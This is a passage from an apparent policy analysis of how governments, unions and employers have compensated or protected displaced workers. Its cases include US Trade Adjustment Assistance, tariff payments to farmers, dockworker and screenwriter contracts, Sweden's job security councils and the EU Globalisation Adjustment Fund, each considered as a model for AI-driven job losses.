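Wage insurance avoids this delay by rewarding people for taking a job quickly. Few people used the government's first version, a trial introduced in 2002. Workers had to find a new job within 26 weeks to qualify, and many had never heard of the scheme. Congress relaxed the rules in 2009, and more than 30,000 people received payments between then and 2021, averaging about $5,600 each.

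Hyman and colleagues studied 76,500 workers and compared those who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. The two groups should be almost identical, except that only the older one qualified for wage insurance straight away. Disability insurance rules also change at 50, which could affect how many people work. To correct for this, the researchers measured the difference between the same age groups among workers whose TAA petitions the government had rejected, and subtracted it from their main result. These workers faced the same change in disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance, so wage insurance couldn't have caused the difference between their age groups.

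Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect faded to zero after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, excluding the insurance payments. That is about 26 percent more than the $68,630 earned by workers just under 50, who were too young for wage insurance but could still use TAA's training and allowances. The $18,000 is therefore a gain over the standard programme, not over no help at all. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner.

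The scheme also paid for itself, since the government's savings on unemployment benefits and its extra tax revenue together exceeded what it spent on the payments. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study in Virginia, was less decisive and suggested that wage insurance and training might have similar long-run effects.

A much larger wage insurance scheme might not work as well. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment insurance claims were eligible for wage insurance, so they could find jobs faster without making it noticeably harder for anyone else. If millions of people qualified, they might compete for the same vacancies. The results also come from people aged about 50, and a 30-year-old might gain more from retraining. Wage insurance didn't make workers more likely to change industries, which could be a problem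 if their old industry kept shrinking.

Private insurers don't offer a real alternative. Workers who expect to lose their jobs would be the most eager to buy a policy, which would raise its price and drive away people with safer jobs.

### Effects on votes and demands for tariffs

TAA may also have reduced the political backlash against trade. Margalit (2011) compared job losses with changes in the president's share of the vote, and found voters reacted more strongly to losses caused by foreign competition than to other losses. But between 2000 and 2004, the president lost less support in areas where the government had approved aid for more of the affected workers. According to Equitable Growth, Margalit also checked whether the government had rejected more claims in Democratic-leaning counties, and found this didn't explain the result.

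Aid also seems to have reduced demand for tariffs. Kim and Pelc, in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, found that counties with past successful TAA petitions made fewer requests for protection from imports, even after accounting for how badly trade had affected them. They found the same pattern within the steel industry, which often asks for tariffs. Rejected petitions had no such effect, which suggests that the aid itself mattered, rather than a county's skill at filing petitions.

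Equitable Growth reports that the political scientists Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found something similar for the 2016 election. Donald Trump, who campaigned against trade deals, won a modestly smaller share of the vote in counties with higher TAA approval rates, in both the Republican primary and the general election. Like the other two studies, this one compares places that may have differed in other ways. A county with a strong union, for example, might file better petitions and also vote differently.

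Kim and Pelc's findings surprised the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, because it thinks TAA failed to win support for trade. They could both be right if the programme calmed opposition in places where workers got help but reached too few workers to change national politics.

These studies complicate Klein's argument, because if helping a small group can limit a backlash, politicians have a selfish reason to do it even when most voters feel safe in their own jobs. But the benefit is easy to miss, since nobody sees the tariff requests that the programme prevented, while its cost appears in every budget.

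### Proving that imports were to blame

Most of TAA's practical problems came from the need to prove why someone had lost a job. The 1962 rules required so much proof that nobody qualified. Later rules were looser, but when a factory was both losing sales to imports and buying new machines, investigators still had to decide which had caused the layoffs. Hyman and colleagues describe investigators as having considerable discretion in these decisions.

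The variation between investigators that made Hyman's study possible was unfair to workers. If an investigator's general approval rate was 10 percentage points higher, a worker's chance of getting aid rose by about 6 points. Aid could also depend on whether the company that had laid the worker off filed the petition. Petitions from employers had an approval rate 22 points higher than those from state career centres, perhaps because employers had better evidence of why their sales had fallen.

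Group petitions suited factory closures better than losses spread across an occupation. Three machine operators from one factory could file together, but three translators laid off by different firms could not, because they hadn't shared a workplace. Service workers couldn't qualify until 2009, even if their employer had moved its call centre abroad. The new House bill would let a single worker file on behalf of a group, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress, but someone would still have to investigate why the jobs were lost. A similar scheme for AI would also require that investigation, without import statistics to help.

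Checking the cause also took time. The law set a deadline of 60 days for decisions in 1974 and shortened it to 40 in 2002, but this period began only when someone filed a petition. Workers then had to hear about the decision, visit a job centre and choose a course. In D'Amico and Schochet's sample, participation peaked in roughly the third quarter after workers lost their jobs. Equitable Growth reports that many people waited months or years for services.

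In 2002, Congress tried to get workers into training sooner by requiring them to start within eight weeks of approval or 16 weeks of losing their job, whichever came later. Some staff thought this rushed people into poor choices. States issued so many exemptions that the deadline did little except create more paperwork.

TAA's complexity may have led some people to stop working permanently. In *Who Gets Compensated Following Trade Liberalization*, Kim and Pelc ask why some workers hurt by trade retrained while others went on disability benefits or retired early, and they point to TAA's difficult politics and complicated administration. Disability benefits were also hard to get, but applicants didn't have to prove that a foreign competitor was responsible for their job loss.

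It's unclear what the country gained from all this costly checking. A furniture worker who loses a job to a machine has the same bills as one who loses it to imports. The checks did keep spending down, and they let presidents present the aid as part of a trade deal. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (2013) notes that the benefits could outweigh the costs if TAA made free-trade laws even modestly easier to pass. That is a reason to pay people hurt by trade in particular, but only while trade laws are under discussion.

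### The response on the five yardsticks

| Yardstick | Trade Adjustment Assistance |
|---|---|
| Aid per displaced worker | About $27,000 per participant in 2009–22; very roughly $6,000 to $12,000 when averaged over everyone displaced |
| Share reached | Roughly a quarter to a half of workers displaced by Chinese competition in the mid-2000s, and probably less |
| Speed | No approvals for almost seven years; later, decisions within 40 to 60 days by law, but often months or years before services began |
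| Duration | Up to 117 weeks of income support for people in training, including UI, or two years of wage insurance |
| Compensation or restriction | Compensation, offered in return for removing restrictions on imports |

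## Farmers, dockworkers and screenwriters: small groups that won protection

Small losses do not always lead to a weak response. In 2018 and 2019, American farmers lost some of their best customers because of a trade dispute, and the government paid them about $23 billion. About 870,000 people received payments for 2019, roughly half a percent of the labour force. Dockworkers and screenwriters are even smaller groups, and both won protection from new technology by bargaining with their employers.

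### Tariff payments to farmers

In 2018, President Trump raised tariffs on steel, aluminium and many Chinese goods. China, Canada, Mexico, the European Union and Turkey responded with tariffs on American products, and India joined them in 2019. Farm goods were an obvious target. The Congressional Research Service's *Retaliatory Tariffs on U.S. Agriculture and USDA's Responses* (2025) notes that the United States exports a lot of them and that buyers can often get the same crops elsewhere. Foreign governments may also choose products from politically important places. Some observers think they picked bourbon because it came from Kentucky, the Senate majority leader's home state.

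Soybean growers lost the most. GAO's *USDA Market Facilitation Program* (2021) shows that soybean exports to the retaliating countries fell by $6.9 billion from 2017 to 2018.

The first retaliatory tariffs began in April 2018, and in July the Department of Agriculture announced up to $12 billion in aid. Most of it went through the new Market Facilitation Program (MFP), which paid farmers directly. The rest went toward buying surplus food, mostly for food banks, and promoting exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Policy* (2018), the agriculture secretary said there would be no further trade aid, but in May 2019 the department announced another $16 billion.

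| | 2018 programme | 2019 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payments | $8.6 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Farms paid | 582,596 | 643,965 |
| Average per farm | $14,791 | $22,312 |
| Limit per person for each type of product | $125,000 | $250,000 |

Congress didn't vote on either programme. The money came from the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government-owned body that has financed farm support since 1933. The corporation has no staff of its own but can borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury (Stubbs, 2021, *The Commodity Credit Corporation (CCC)*). Each year Congress covers its losses, which restores its ability to borrow. Its charter lets the agriculture secretary support farm prices in almost any way, including direct payments.

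Congress limited this power from fiscal year 2012 through 2017, after critics objected to the Obama administration spending $348 million on disaster aid for farmers without a specific mandate from Congress. The spending law for 2018 dropped the limits, and a few months later the Trump administration used the same power to announce aid more than 30 times as large.

Once the department had spent the money, Congress could hardly refuse to replace it. If the corporation reached its borrowing limit, all its operations would stop, including the regular farm programmes Congress had already approved. Lawmakers changed the timing of the annual payment to prevent this.

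The department also moved quickly because it estimated farmers' losses instead of waiting to measure them. It made its 2018 estimate before the harvest and its 2019 estimate before farmers had finished planting. It skipped the usual period for public comment on new rules, and the first payments for 2019 went out that August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Policy*. By comparison, the median TAA investigation took 72 days in late 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

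### Payments that exceeded the damage

The department calculated the damage to each crop by multiplying past exports by the percentage it expected the tariffs to cut:

estimated damage = baseline exports × expected percentage fall

For the 2018 programme, the department used the previous year's trade as its baseline. China had imported $391 million of American wheat in 2017, and the department expected tariffs to reduce that by 61 percent, so it estimated the damage at $238 million. For 2019, it found the best year for each type of wheat between 2009 and 2018 and added those amounts together. The new baseline was over $1.3 billion, more than China had bought in any single year. Assuming the same 61 percent fall, the department estimated the damage at $836 million, more than twice the value of all the American wheat China imported in 2017.

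GAO concluded that baselines like this one were unrepresentative and inflated the damage estimates. The department's economists replied that no single baseline was correct and that senior officials had chosen this one. Officials also said this baseline accounted for older trade barriers that had already reduced some exports.

In 2019, the department replaced its separate rates for the main field crops with a single rate per acre for each county, partly to avoid influencing what farmers planted. A corn grower's payment then depended on what else was grown in the county. Corn growers in the South received an average of $69 an acre and those in the West $29. Corn growers got about $3 billion more than the department's estimate of the damage to corn, while growers of soybeans, sorghum and cotton got less than the estimates for their crops.

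Estimates of the losses vary widely. In 2022, the department's research service put lost exports at about $27 billion between July 2018 and December 2019, so the direct payments would equal about 85 percent of the loss. But one academic study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that soybean losses were only $3.2 billion over the two years and that the government had overpaid for them by $5.4 billion. Farmers also sold some of their crops to other buyers, and total farm sales barely changed, from $370 billion in 2017 to $372 billion in 2018 and $369 billion in 2019. Workers hurt by Chinese imports did far worse, since extra government payments replaced only about 15 percent of the earnings lost in exposed areas.

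The money went mainly to people who already owned or ran farms. For most crops, recipients had to contribute land, capital or equipment as well as work or management, so a hired labourer who lost hours because of the tariffs got nothing. GAO's *USDA Market Facilitation Program* (2020) found that doubling the payment limits added $519 million to the cost in 2019. Average payments per person ranged from $1,686 in Rhode Island to $42,545 in Georgia. A later GAO review, also titled *USDA Market Facilitation Program*, found that $163.4 million went to farms and farmers with incomes above $900,000 a year, which the rules allowed if at least three-quarters of the income came from farming, ranching or forestry. Farmers from historically underserved groups, including new farmers and veterans, received 3.6 percent of the total. USDA began checking the accuracy of the 2019 payments but abandoned the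 review because it had other priorities.

### Farmers and displaced workers compared

The Congressional Research Service puts TAA's budget for fiscal 2019 at $790 million, or about $740 million after automatic cuts. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program FY 2020 Annual Report* (2021) says that 23,436 people received benefits or services in fiscal 2020, 17 percent fewer than the year before, which implies about 28,000 in fiscal 2019.

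| 2019 | Payments to farmers | TAA |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $14.4 billion | About $740 million |
| People helped | 870,427 | About 28,000 |
| Average per person helped | $16,507 | About $26,000 |

The TAA average assumes that the government spent the whole budget that year, which it may not have done. Still, a worker who got into the programme probably cost the government more than a typical farmer did, but the farm programme reached about 30 times as many people. About 90,000 workers became eligible for TAA in 2019, more than three times the number who received anything from it that year. Much of TAA's money also paid for training, whereas farmers got cash to spend as they liked and usually kept their farms.

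Even a worker hurt by the same foreign tariffs might not have qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021) notes that TAA could be of limited help to people who lost jobs because exports fell. If China stopped buying from an Iowa soybean farm and an Ohio machinery factory, the farmer would get a payment within months, but the factory's workers might get only unemployment insurance.

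Both groups' losses came from trade policy, and nobody could seriously accuse either group of laziness. But the farmers' losses came soon after a decision by a president who was still in office and needed their votes. The department announced the first payments less than four months before the November 2018 congressional elections.

Farmers also benefit from the Senate's two seats per state, which give small farm states far more influence than their populations would suggest. North Dakota received $693 million for 2019, more than $900 for every resident. The payments are a clear case of Wilson's client politics, since the cost to the rest of the country, roughly $70 a year for each employed American, was easy to ignore.

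### New payments in 2026

The United States raised tariffs again in 2025, and China and Canada retaliated against American farm goods. That December, the Trump administration announced another $12 billion for farmers. The Department of Agriculture said that $11 billion of this would be one-time payments at a fixed rate per acre for each crop, and cited the same charter as the legal authority for them (USDA 2025).

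The official explanation was broader this time. The administration blamed high production costs and the Biden administration's failure to make new trade deals, and the Louisiana Department of Agriculture and Forestry's *USDA announces enrollment period for Farmer Bridge Payments* (2026) also mentions "temporary trade market disruptions". Farmers didn't have to prove which of these had hurt them. Enrolment opened on February 23, less than two months after the USDA published the payment rates, and farmers could use pre-filled applications.

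TAA's budget for the 2026 fiscal year is less than half a percent of the new farm aid. The farm programmes also have a stronger institution behind them. The agriculture secretary already has the money and legal power to help farmers, as well as local offices with records of how much land each farmer plants. The labour secretary has no similar fund for workers whose occupation loses its work.

### Dockworkers who sold their work rules

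Dockworkers had less help from the government, but they could shut down a port. In the 1950s, ships on the West Coast still carried most cargo in sacks, crates and barrels, which gangs of workers moved by hand. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, had won rules that kept many people employed. One limited each sling load to 2,100 pounds. Others set the size of gangs or made workers handle the same cargo twice, for example by taking goods off a pallet and putting them back on.

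Containers and forklifts threatened dockworkers' jobs, and their union's president, Harry Bridges, concluded that the union couldn't resist machines forever. In October 1960, the union and the employers' association signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. It let employers introduce machines and drop many of the old work rules. In exchange, employers promised to pay about $29 million into a fund by mid-1966 and not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of the changes.

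The fund provided two main benefits. If machines reduced the available work, registered workers would still receive pay for an average of 35 hours a week. Those with 25 years of service could also retire at 62 instead of 65, with a monthly payment until they reached the normal retirement age:

$220 a month × 36 months = $7,920

A worker who stayed until 65 could take the same amount as a lump sum. It would be worth more than $80,000 today.

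The employers never had to use the wage guarantee, because trade grew and many older workers retired. When the agreement came up for renewal in 1966, registered workers divided the $13 million set aside for the guarantee. It's hard to know how well the deal would have worked in a slump, and the guarantee didn't cover a general fall in trade.

The guarantee in the dockworkers' agreement didn't cover newer workers with only partial registration, known as B men, and casual workers had even less protection. The easiest way to reduce a workforce without layoffs is to hire fewer new people, so some of the harm fell on young men who would otherwise have got jobs on the docks and who couldn't vote on the agreement.

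The dockworkers' union was unusual in choosing compensation over restriction, but it could do so only because it already had work rules to trade. Every rule it gave up saved the employers money, and the workers received part of the savings. Translators and marketers have no such rules, so employers can replace them with AI without having to pay for anyone's consent.

### The current contract on the East and Gulf coasts

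The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, has been much less willing to accept automation. About 45,000 of its members went on strike on October 1, 2024. They returned to work three days later, after employers offered a raise of about 62 percent over six years, but the two sides did not agree on automation until January 2025. The contract runs until September 2030.

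The dockworkers' contract continues an earlier ban on fully automated equipment, which works without any human involvement. Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment, such as cranes that stack containers mostly by themselves, but they must first agree on staffing levels with the union. They must also add jobs when they add certain cranes. A port can therefore become more productive, but it can't use these machines to replace most of its workers.

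Leaders of both parties supported the union. President Biden refused to use a federal law that could have suspended the strike, and Donald Trump publicly backed the union's position on automation before taking office. The strike took place five weeks before a presidential election, and a long strike would have caused shortages and raised prices.

Employers probably passed much of the cost to shipping customers, and so to everyone who buys imported goods. The contract also makes it harder for American ports to copy highly automated ports abroad, although automation doesn't always make a port more efficient.

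### The Armour automation fund

Having a union isn't always enough to win protection. In 1959, the meatpacking company Armour closed six plants, which put about 5,000 people out of work. Its contract with two unions that year created an automation fund to study the problem and help displaced workers retrain or move. The company paid in a small amount for each hundred pounds of meat it shipped, up to $500,000.

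That would have been only $100 for each of the 5,000 workers, or about 1 percent of what a long-serving dockworker could collect on retirement. The fund also had to pay for research. When a plant in Oklahoma City closed in 1960, the committee that ran the fund offered training to the plant's former workers. It judged most of the applicants unsuitable, and few of those who took a course found work that used their new skills. Later contracts added longer notice of closures, better rights to transfer to other plants and weekly payments for some workers waiting for a transfer.

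Armour's workers were organised before they lost their jobs, and the cause of the losses was fairly clear, yet they got much less than the dockworkers because they had less bargaining power. A strike puts little pressure on a company that wants to close the plant, and other firms were opening modern plants in rural areas, often with lower wages. Shipping companies, by contrast, couldn't move the port of San Francisco. An employer who can replace customer support staff with software, or send the work abroad, is in a position more like Armour's than the shipping companies'.

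### What screenwriters won in 2023

About 11,500 film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike on May 2, 2023. Pay from streaming services was a central issue, but the guild also wanted limits on AI. The studios rejected its first proposal on AI and offered annual meetings to discuss new technology. Actors also went on strike in mid-July, and together the two groups shut down most scripted production in the United States. The writers' strike lasted 148 days, and the September agreement contained the AI rules that the studios had refused to discuss in May.

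The rules were mainly about pay and credit. Studios generally pay less for rewriting a script than for writing an original one, so a studio could have asked a chatbot for a poor first draft, hired a writer to fix it, and paid only for a rewrite. Under the contract, AI can't be a writer and its output doesn't count as source material, so someone who turned a chatbot's draft into a usable script would still get the pay and credit of a first writer.

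The contract had several other terms:

- Studios couldn't require writers to use AI, although writers could choose to use it if the studio agreed.
- Studios had to tell writers if any material they handed over came from AI.
- The guild kept its right to argue that studios couldn't use members' scripts to train AI, but it didn't win a ban or a payment for training.
- Many television series had to employ a minimum number of writers, which protected jobs whether or not AI was the threat.

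These rules restrict how studios use AI. They provide no money for writers who can't find work and can't make a studio commission more programmes. The guild counted 42 percent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than the season before. AI probably had little to do with the drop, since the strike had stopped production and streaming companies were cutting back, but it shows how little the AI rules could do for an unemployed writer.

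The contract expired on May 1, 2026, so the guild had to renegotiate its AI terms less than three years after winning them. Models had improved a great deal in the meantime. In 2023, studios needed the writers back because a chatbot couldn't replace them and produce a good series. The same strike would be weaker against studios that could make programmes without writers. Dockworkers on the West Coast also made their deal early, before containers had taken over most cargo. An occupation that waits until AI can do most of its work may have little leverage if it strikes.

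### Professions that the law protects

State laws reserve diagnosis, prescriptions and legal representation largely for people with a licence, so doctors and lawyers rarely need to strike to keep these tasks. A company that sells these services without a licence can face fines or prosecution. In 2025, Illinois applied the same idea to AI by banning it from providing therapy, though therapists can still use it for administrative work. Licensing rules protect patients and clients from bad advice, but they also raise prices, and people who can't afford a lawyer may prefer a cheap chatbot to no help. More than a fifth of employed Americans hold a licence, but many licences protect only a title or a narrow set of tasks. A law firm that must have a lawyer sign a contract can still use AI to draft it and then hire fewer junior lawyers and paralegals.

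### What these groups had

| | Farmers | Dockworkers | Screenwriters | Armour workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised before the loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could stop work that others needed | Not really | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Lived in politically important places | Yes | Sometimes | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Had access to a large standing fund | Yes | No | No | No |
| Response | Strong compensation | Strong compensation in 1960, strong restriction in 2025 | Fairly strong restriction | Weak compensation |

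All four groups were organised, but only three did well, so organisation seems necessary but not sufficient. The farmers used their organisation to win money through elections and a fund that was already available. Dockworkers and screenwriters could impose large losses on their employers. Armour's workers had neither advantage.

These cases are a biased sample, because people remember the groups that won. Many strong unions failed to prevent job losses, and the steelworkers who helped create TAA later saw much of their industry disappear. The cases show that a small group can win a strong response, but not how often this happens.

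These cases also weaken the idea that voters must fear the same losses themselves before they will pay to protect others. Few Americans expected to lose money on soybeans. Taxpayers, shoppers and viewers each paid too little to make opposition worthwhile. Sympathy may have helped, since farmers are popular, but the public never voted on the farm payments.

Outsiders in the same line of work had the best reason to complain. Hired farm labourers, casual dockworkers and would-be screenwriters gained little from these arrangements or stood to lose from them. When the studios closed, camera crews and caterers also lost months of pay. A strong response for an occupation can therefore do little for many of the people who depend on it.

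### How many exposed workers have similar protection

Few of the workers who seem most exposed to AI belong to a union. In 2024, about 10 percent of American employees were union members, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rate was around a third in teaching and library work, but only about 3 to 5 percent in computing, sales, and business and finance. It was just under 10 percent in office and administrative jobs, which include the heavily unionised postal service.

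These four groups of occupations employ more than 40 million people, and roughly one in 20 is a union member. Even that share overstates their power to resist AI, because many of the members work for governments, where strikes are often illegal, and a typical union contract has no AI rules as specific as the screenwriters'. Perhaps 2 to 3 million people in these occupations have a union that could bargain over automation, and only a small fraction of them could shut down an industry.

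Freelancers are in a worse position because federal labour law gives employees, but not independent contractors, a right to bargain collectively, and competition law can treat an agreement between contractors on prices as illegal price-fixing. A group of freelance translators who jointly refused to edit AI translations below a certain rate could get into legal trouble. Screenwriters also move from job to job, but the studios hire them as employees, so their guild can set minimum terms for the whole industry.

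Office workers could still organise, and fear of AI might encourage them to. But they would have to do it while employers still need them, and with almost no existing organisation to build on. They are also spread across thousands of firms and most congressional districts, so no senator depends on accountants' votes the way a senator from North Dakota depends on farmers' votes.

### The response on the five yardsticks

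| Yardstick | Farmers, 2018–19 | West Coast dockworkers, 1960 | Screenwriters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid per displaced worker | An average of $14,791 per farm for 2018 and $22,312 for 2019, though most recipients kept their farms | $7,920 on retirement after 25 years, and a guaranteed 35 hours' pay a week | No money for writers without work |
| Share reached | Most growers of the eligible crops, but not hired labourers | Fully registered workers, but not B men or casual workers | Writers employed under guild contracts |
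| Speed | Announced about three months after the first foreign tariffs | Agreed before most of the work disappeared | Agreed before AI could replace most writers |
| Duration | Two years, with new payments in 2026 | Over five years, then renewed | Until May 2026, when the terms came up for bargaining again |
| Compensation or restriction | Compensation | Compensation in return for giving up restrictions | Restriction |

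## Sweden's job security councils and the EU's fund for displaced workers

Most Swedish employees have something like both the American farmers' standing fund and the dockworkers' contract. Sweden's job security councils are non-profit bodies that help people who have lost their jobs, or soon will, to find new ones. Employers and unions run the councils jointly, and employers fund them through a payroll levy, so politicians don't have to vote for aid when a company cuts staff. The European Union also has a standing fund, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund (EGF), but it is much smaller and the EU has to approve every case.

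### How a laid-off office worker gets help in Sweden

TRR, the main council for office workers in private companies, dates from 1974 and covers roughly 1 million people. Other councils serve blue-collar workers, government employees and people in the arts. Coverage depends on whether the workplace has a collective agreement, not on whether the worker belongs to a union. According to *Om du blir uppsagd* (2025), a leaflet from Afa Försäkring, an insurer owned by employers and unions, about 90 percent of Swedish employees have insurance through such agreements.

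Suppose a publisher dismisses a 45-year-old translator. The legal ground will be "shortage of work", which in Sweden covers any dismissal for reasons that aren't personal, whether the publisher lost customers, moved the work abroad or bought translation software. Nobody investigates which of these happened. According to PTK's *Omställning och kompetens* (2022), a guide from the white-collar unions' bargaining body, people who agree to leave also qualify for support if the employer initiated the departure because of a shortage of work. Citing a shortage of work also largely settles the question of blame, since the employer is declaring that the worker wasn't the problem.

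According to Government Executive (2017), the employer tells the council about the layoffs, and the council then visits the workplace to explain its services and matches each worker with a counsellor. The counsellor gives advice on careers and job searches, and can pay for a course or arrange to have the worker's skills formally certified. Apolitical reports that counsellors stay in regular contact until the worker finds a job.

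Sweden's job security councils usually start helping laid-off workers well before their jobs end. *Uppföljning och analys av det grundläggande omställnings- och kompetensstödet*, published in February 2026 by the government agency Kammarkollegiet, uses data from most of the councils. About 37,000 people a year began transition support between October 2022 and September 2025. Among those dismissed for shortage of work, the median person started 64 to 78 days before their last day, depending on the year. Long notice periods make this early start possible. The basic service lasts up to 12 months, though some councils continue for longer.

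### Income while searching or studying

Councils and insurers supplement state unemployment benefits. TRR's payments depend on age and years of service, and Government Executive describes them as quite generous for people over 40. A full-time blue-collar worker aged 40 to 49 who lost a job in 2025 could get a lump sum of 41,558 kronor before tax (about $4,200 at 10 kronor to the dollar), according to Afa Försäkring.

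Workers have to join parts of Sweden's safety net before they need them, and those who haven't joined get much less. LO's *Trygghet när livet förändras* (2026), a report from the blue-collar union federation, gives the example of an industrial worker who is unemployed for six months. Someone in a union and an unemployment insurance fund, at a workplace with a collective agreement, would receive over 120,000 kronor more than someone with no insurance. LO has a reason to choose a striking example because it wants to recruit members, but the gap is real.

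A 2022 reform added support for studying as part of a bargain that gave employers looser rules on dismissal. West Coast dockworkers had made a similar trade when they gave up work rules for guaranteed pay. The Swedish state now replaces 80 percent of lost wages during a course, up to a cap, for a total of 44 weeks. In 2022 the cap was 21,298 kronor a month, so someone who had earned 40,000 got 53 percent of their old wage. Students could also borrow from the state, and those covered by the new agreement could ask their job security council to top up the grant.

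Applicants must have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years, but they don't need to have lost their job, so a translator who expects to be laid off can retrain first. The state agency that pays the grants asks the applicant's council whether the course would help. The agency normally refuses to fund a move into an overcrowded occupation, but it can fund further training in the applicant's current field even when competition for jobs there is strong. If AI is shrinking that field, the agency could end up paying people to train for jobs that won't exist.

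Omställningsfonden's *Längtan efter livslångt lärande* (2023) reports that more than 47,000 people had applied for the study grant since October 2022, while there was funding for nearly 9,000 and too few staff to process the applications. CSN's *Budgetunderlag 2027–2029* (2026) requests 2.42 billion kronor for 2027. At the maximum of 5,275 kronor a week given by Seim and Fredriksson (2024), that would pay for about 10,400 people to study for the full 44 weeks. SNS's *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet* (2024) notes the risk that some recipients would have studied anyway. The grant is the least automatic part of the system, because it depends on the state budget and displaced workers have to compete for it with people who still have jobs.

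### Why the success rates look so good

TRR, one of the Swedish councils, placed 88 percent of laid-off workers in new jobs in 2016, according to TUAC's *The Swedish Job Security Councils*. Across all the councils, 85 percent were back in work within a year, according to Apolitical.

Kammarkollegiet reports lower figures, with about 70 percent of people employed 12 months after they started getting support and about 75 percent after 24 months. Roughly half of those dismissed for shortage of work never registered as unemployed, although some of them had retired or fallen ill. Among people who started getting support in 2022 and 2023, about 40 percent were unemployed, typically for three or four months, before finding work or a course. About 10 percent became unemployed and had found neither by June 2025.

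The Swedish economy was weak in these years, which explains some of the difference. Another part may be a matter of who gets counted. Of the 7,585 people who started in the first quarter of 2023, 5,227 had a job, a business or a place on a course by the time the councils reported their outcomes. But 1,525 were still receiving support after a year, and the councils had no follow-up for another 615. The success rate depends heavily on whether those two groups are included:

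5,227 ÷ 7,585 = 69%, but 5,227 ÷ 5,445 = 96%

The councils may not calculate their published rates in exactly this way, but a high percentage means little unless the reader knows which workers are in the denominator.

A bigger problem is that many clients would have found work without help. *Structural transformation of the Swedish labor market*, a 2023 report from the research institute SNS, found that the typical Swedish layoff has no long-run effect on earnings. Plant closures and other large layoffs, however, cut earnings by 20 percent in the following year, and some of the loss lasts for many years. Kammarkollegiet also noticed that clients were most likely to leave in their first week, perhaps because some hardly needed a counsellor.

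The best test compares similar people with and without the service. *Early counselling of displaced workers* (Andersson, 2018) used the eligibility rules to do this for blue-collar workers who had been in their jobs for a short time and lost them in mass layoffs. The American wage insurance study similarly compared workers just under and just over 50. Andersson found no effect on the chance of becoming unemployed, the length of unemployment or income. But the workers' next jobs lasted longer with the service, which suggests better matches.

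This result is disappointing for a service with an 85 percent success rate. It is the strongest evidence here on what counselling achieves, and it doesn't support the idea that counselling alone gets people back to work sooner. The notice period and the money may matter more. The result doesn't prove that the councils are useless, because the workers who missed out on counselling could still go to the public employment office, and because a young factory worker may need less advice than an office worker who has spent 20 years in one occupation.

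### More per person when fewer people lose their jobs

For many years the levy for office workers was 0.3 percent of payroll. If everyone earns about the same, the money it raises for each person who loses a job is:

levy per laid-off worker = levy rate × annual salary ÷ share of workers laid off in a year

If workers earn 500,000 kronor a year and one in 50 is laid off, which is close to TRR's recent caseload, that comes to 75,000 kronor, or about $7,500, for each laid-off worker. The money has to cover counselling, courses and payments to older workers, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost per person.

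If one worker in 10 lost a job instead, the same levy would raise 15,000 kronor for each of them. The councils can draw on reserves or increase the levy, but their funding provides more for each displaced worker when the shock is smaller, the opposite of the pattern Klein describes. Large shocks strain the councils. TRR received twice as many applications in March to May 2020 as a year earlier, according to Eurofound's *Job security councils* (2022).

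Swedish employers and unions agreed on the levy before anyone knew whose jobs would go, when it looked like insurance to everyone. Now nobody has to persuade a majority whose jobs are safe to help a particular group, such as translators. The help these groups get doesn't necessarily mean that Swedes are more sympathetic to them than Americans are.

### The EU fund

The EGF began in 2007 to respond to job losses caused by changes in world trade. It pays part of the cost of services such as training, careers advice and help with starting a business, while national governments usually pay the rest. At first a government could normally apply only after at least 1,000 redundancies. The EU later cut this minimum to 500, and in 2021 to 200.

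The 2021 rules also dropped the need to show a particular cause. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) says the fund now covers any large restructuring "regardless of its cause" and names automation among the causes the fund is meant for. Layoffs caused by AI would qualify if they were large enough.

The fund's main limit is its budget. In 2024 the EU cut the fund's annual ceiling from €186 million to €30 million in 2018 prices, or about €35 million today. The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament approves €6.91m fund to help redundant workers in three nations* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Parliament approved €3.8 million for 1,010 former workers of the Cora hypermarket chain in Belgium and €2.7 million for 400 car-industry workers in Spain. The two grants average about €4,600 a person. At that rate, the whole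 annual budget would help about 7,600 people across 27 countries, while Sweden's councils take on nearly five times as many each year.

Cora closed in December 2025. The European Commission proposed the aid on July 16, 2026 (García, 2026, *La Comisión propone 6,5 millones de euros*), and Parliament voted on October 7, about ten months after the closure. The workers may have received help sooner, because a government can start the services first and claim the money back, but it then risks the EU refusing to reimburse it.

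No report on the 2026 cases discussed here attributes the layoffs to AI. The case closest to AI displacement is a €1.1 million grant for 351 Finnish paper workers. The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €1.1m rescue package for Finland’s struggling paper workers* (2026) cites Parliament's explanation that digitalisation had reduced demand for paper, along with trade disruption after Russia's border with Finland closed. The Finnish plan does include AI, but as a pilot project to identify what local employers need.

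In spring 2026 the EU extended the fund to people who are about to lose their jobs. Parliament backed the change by 566 votes to 67, according to the European Parliament's *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund* (2026). This brings the fund closer to the Swedish practice of helping early, with some important differences:

- A single company must be planning at least 200 redundancies in one country, although governments can make exceptions for small labour markets and small firms.
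- The company has to ask for the money and pay the share that a government would otherwise pay.
- The EU contributes at most €4 million per company in each country each year, and only for services, so workers get no allowances.
- At least 40 percent of the annual budget is initially set aside for people who have already lost their jobs.

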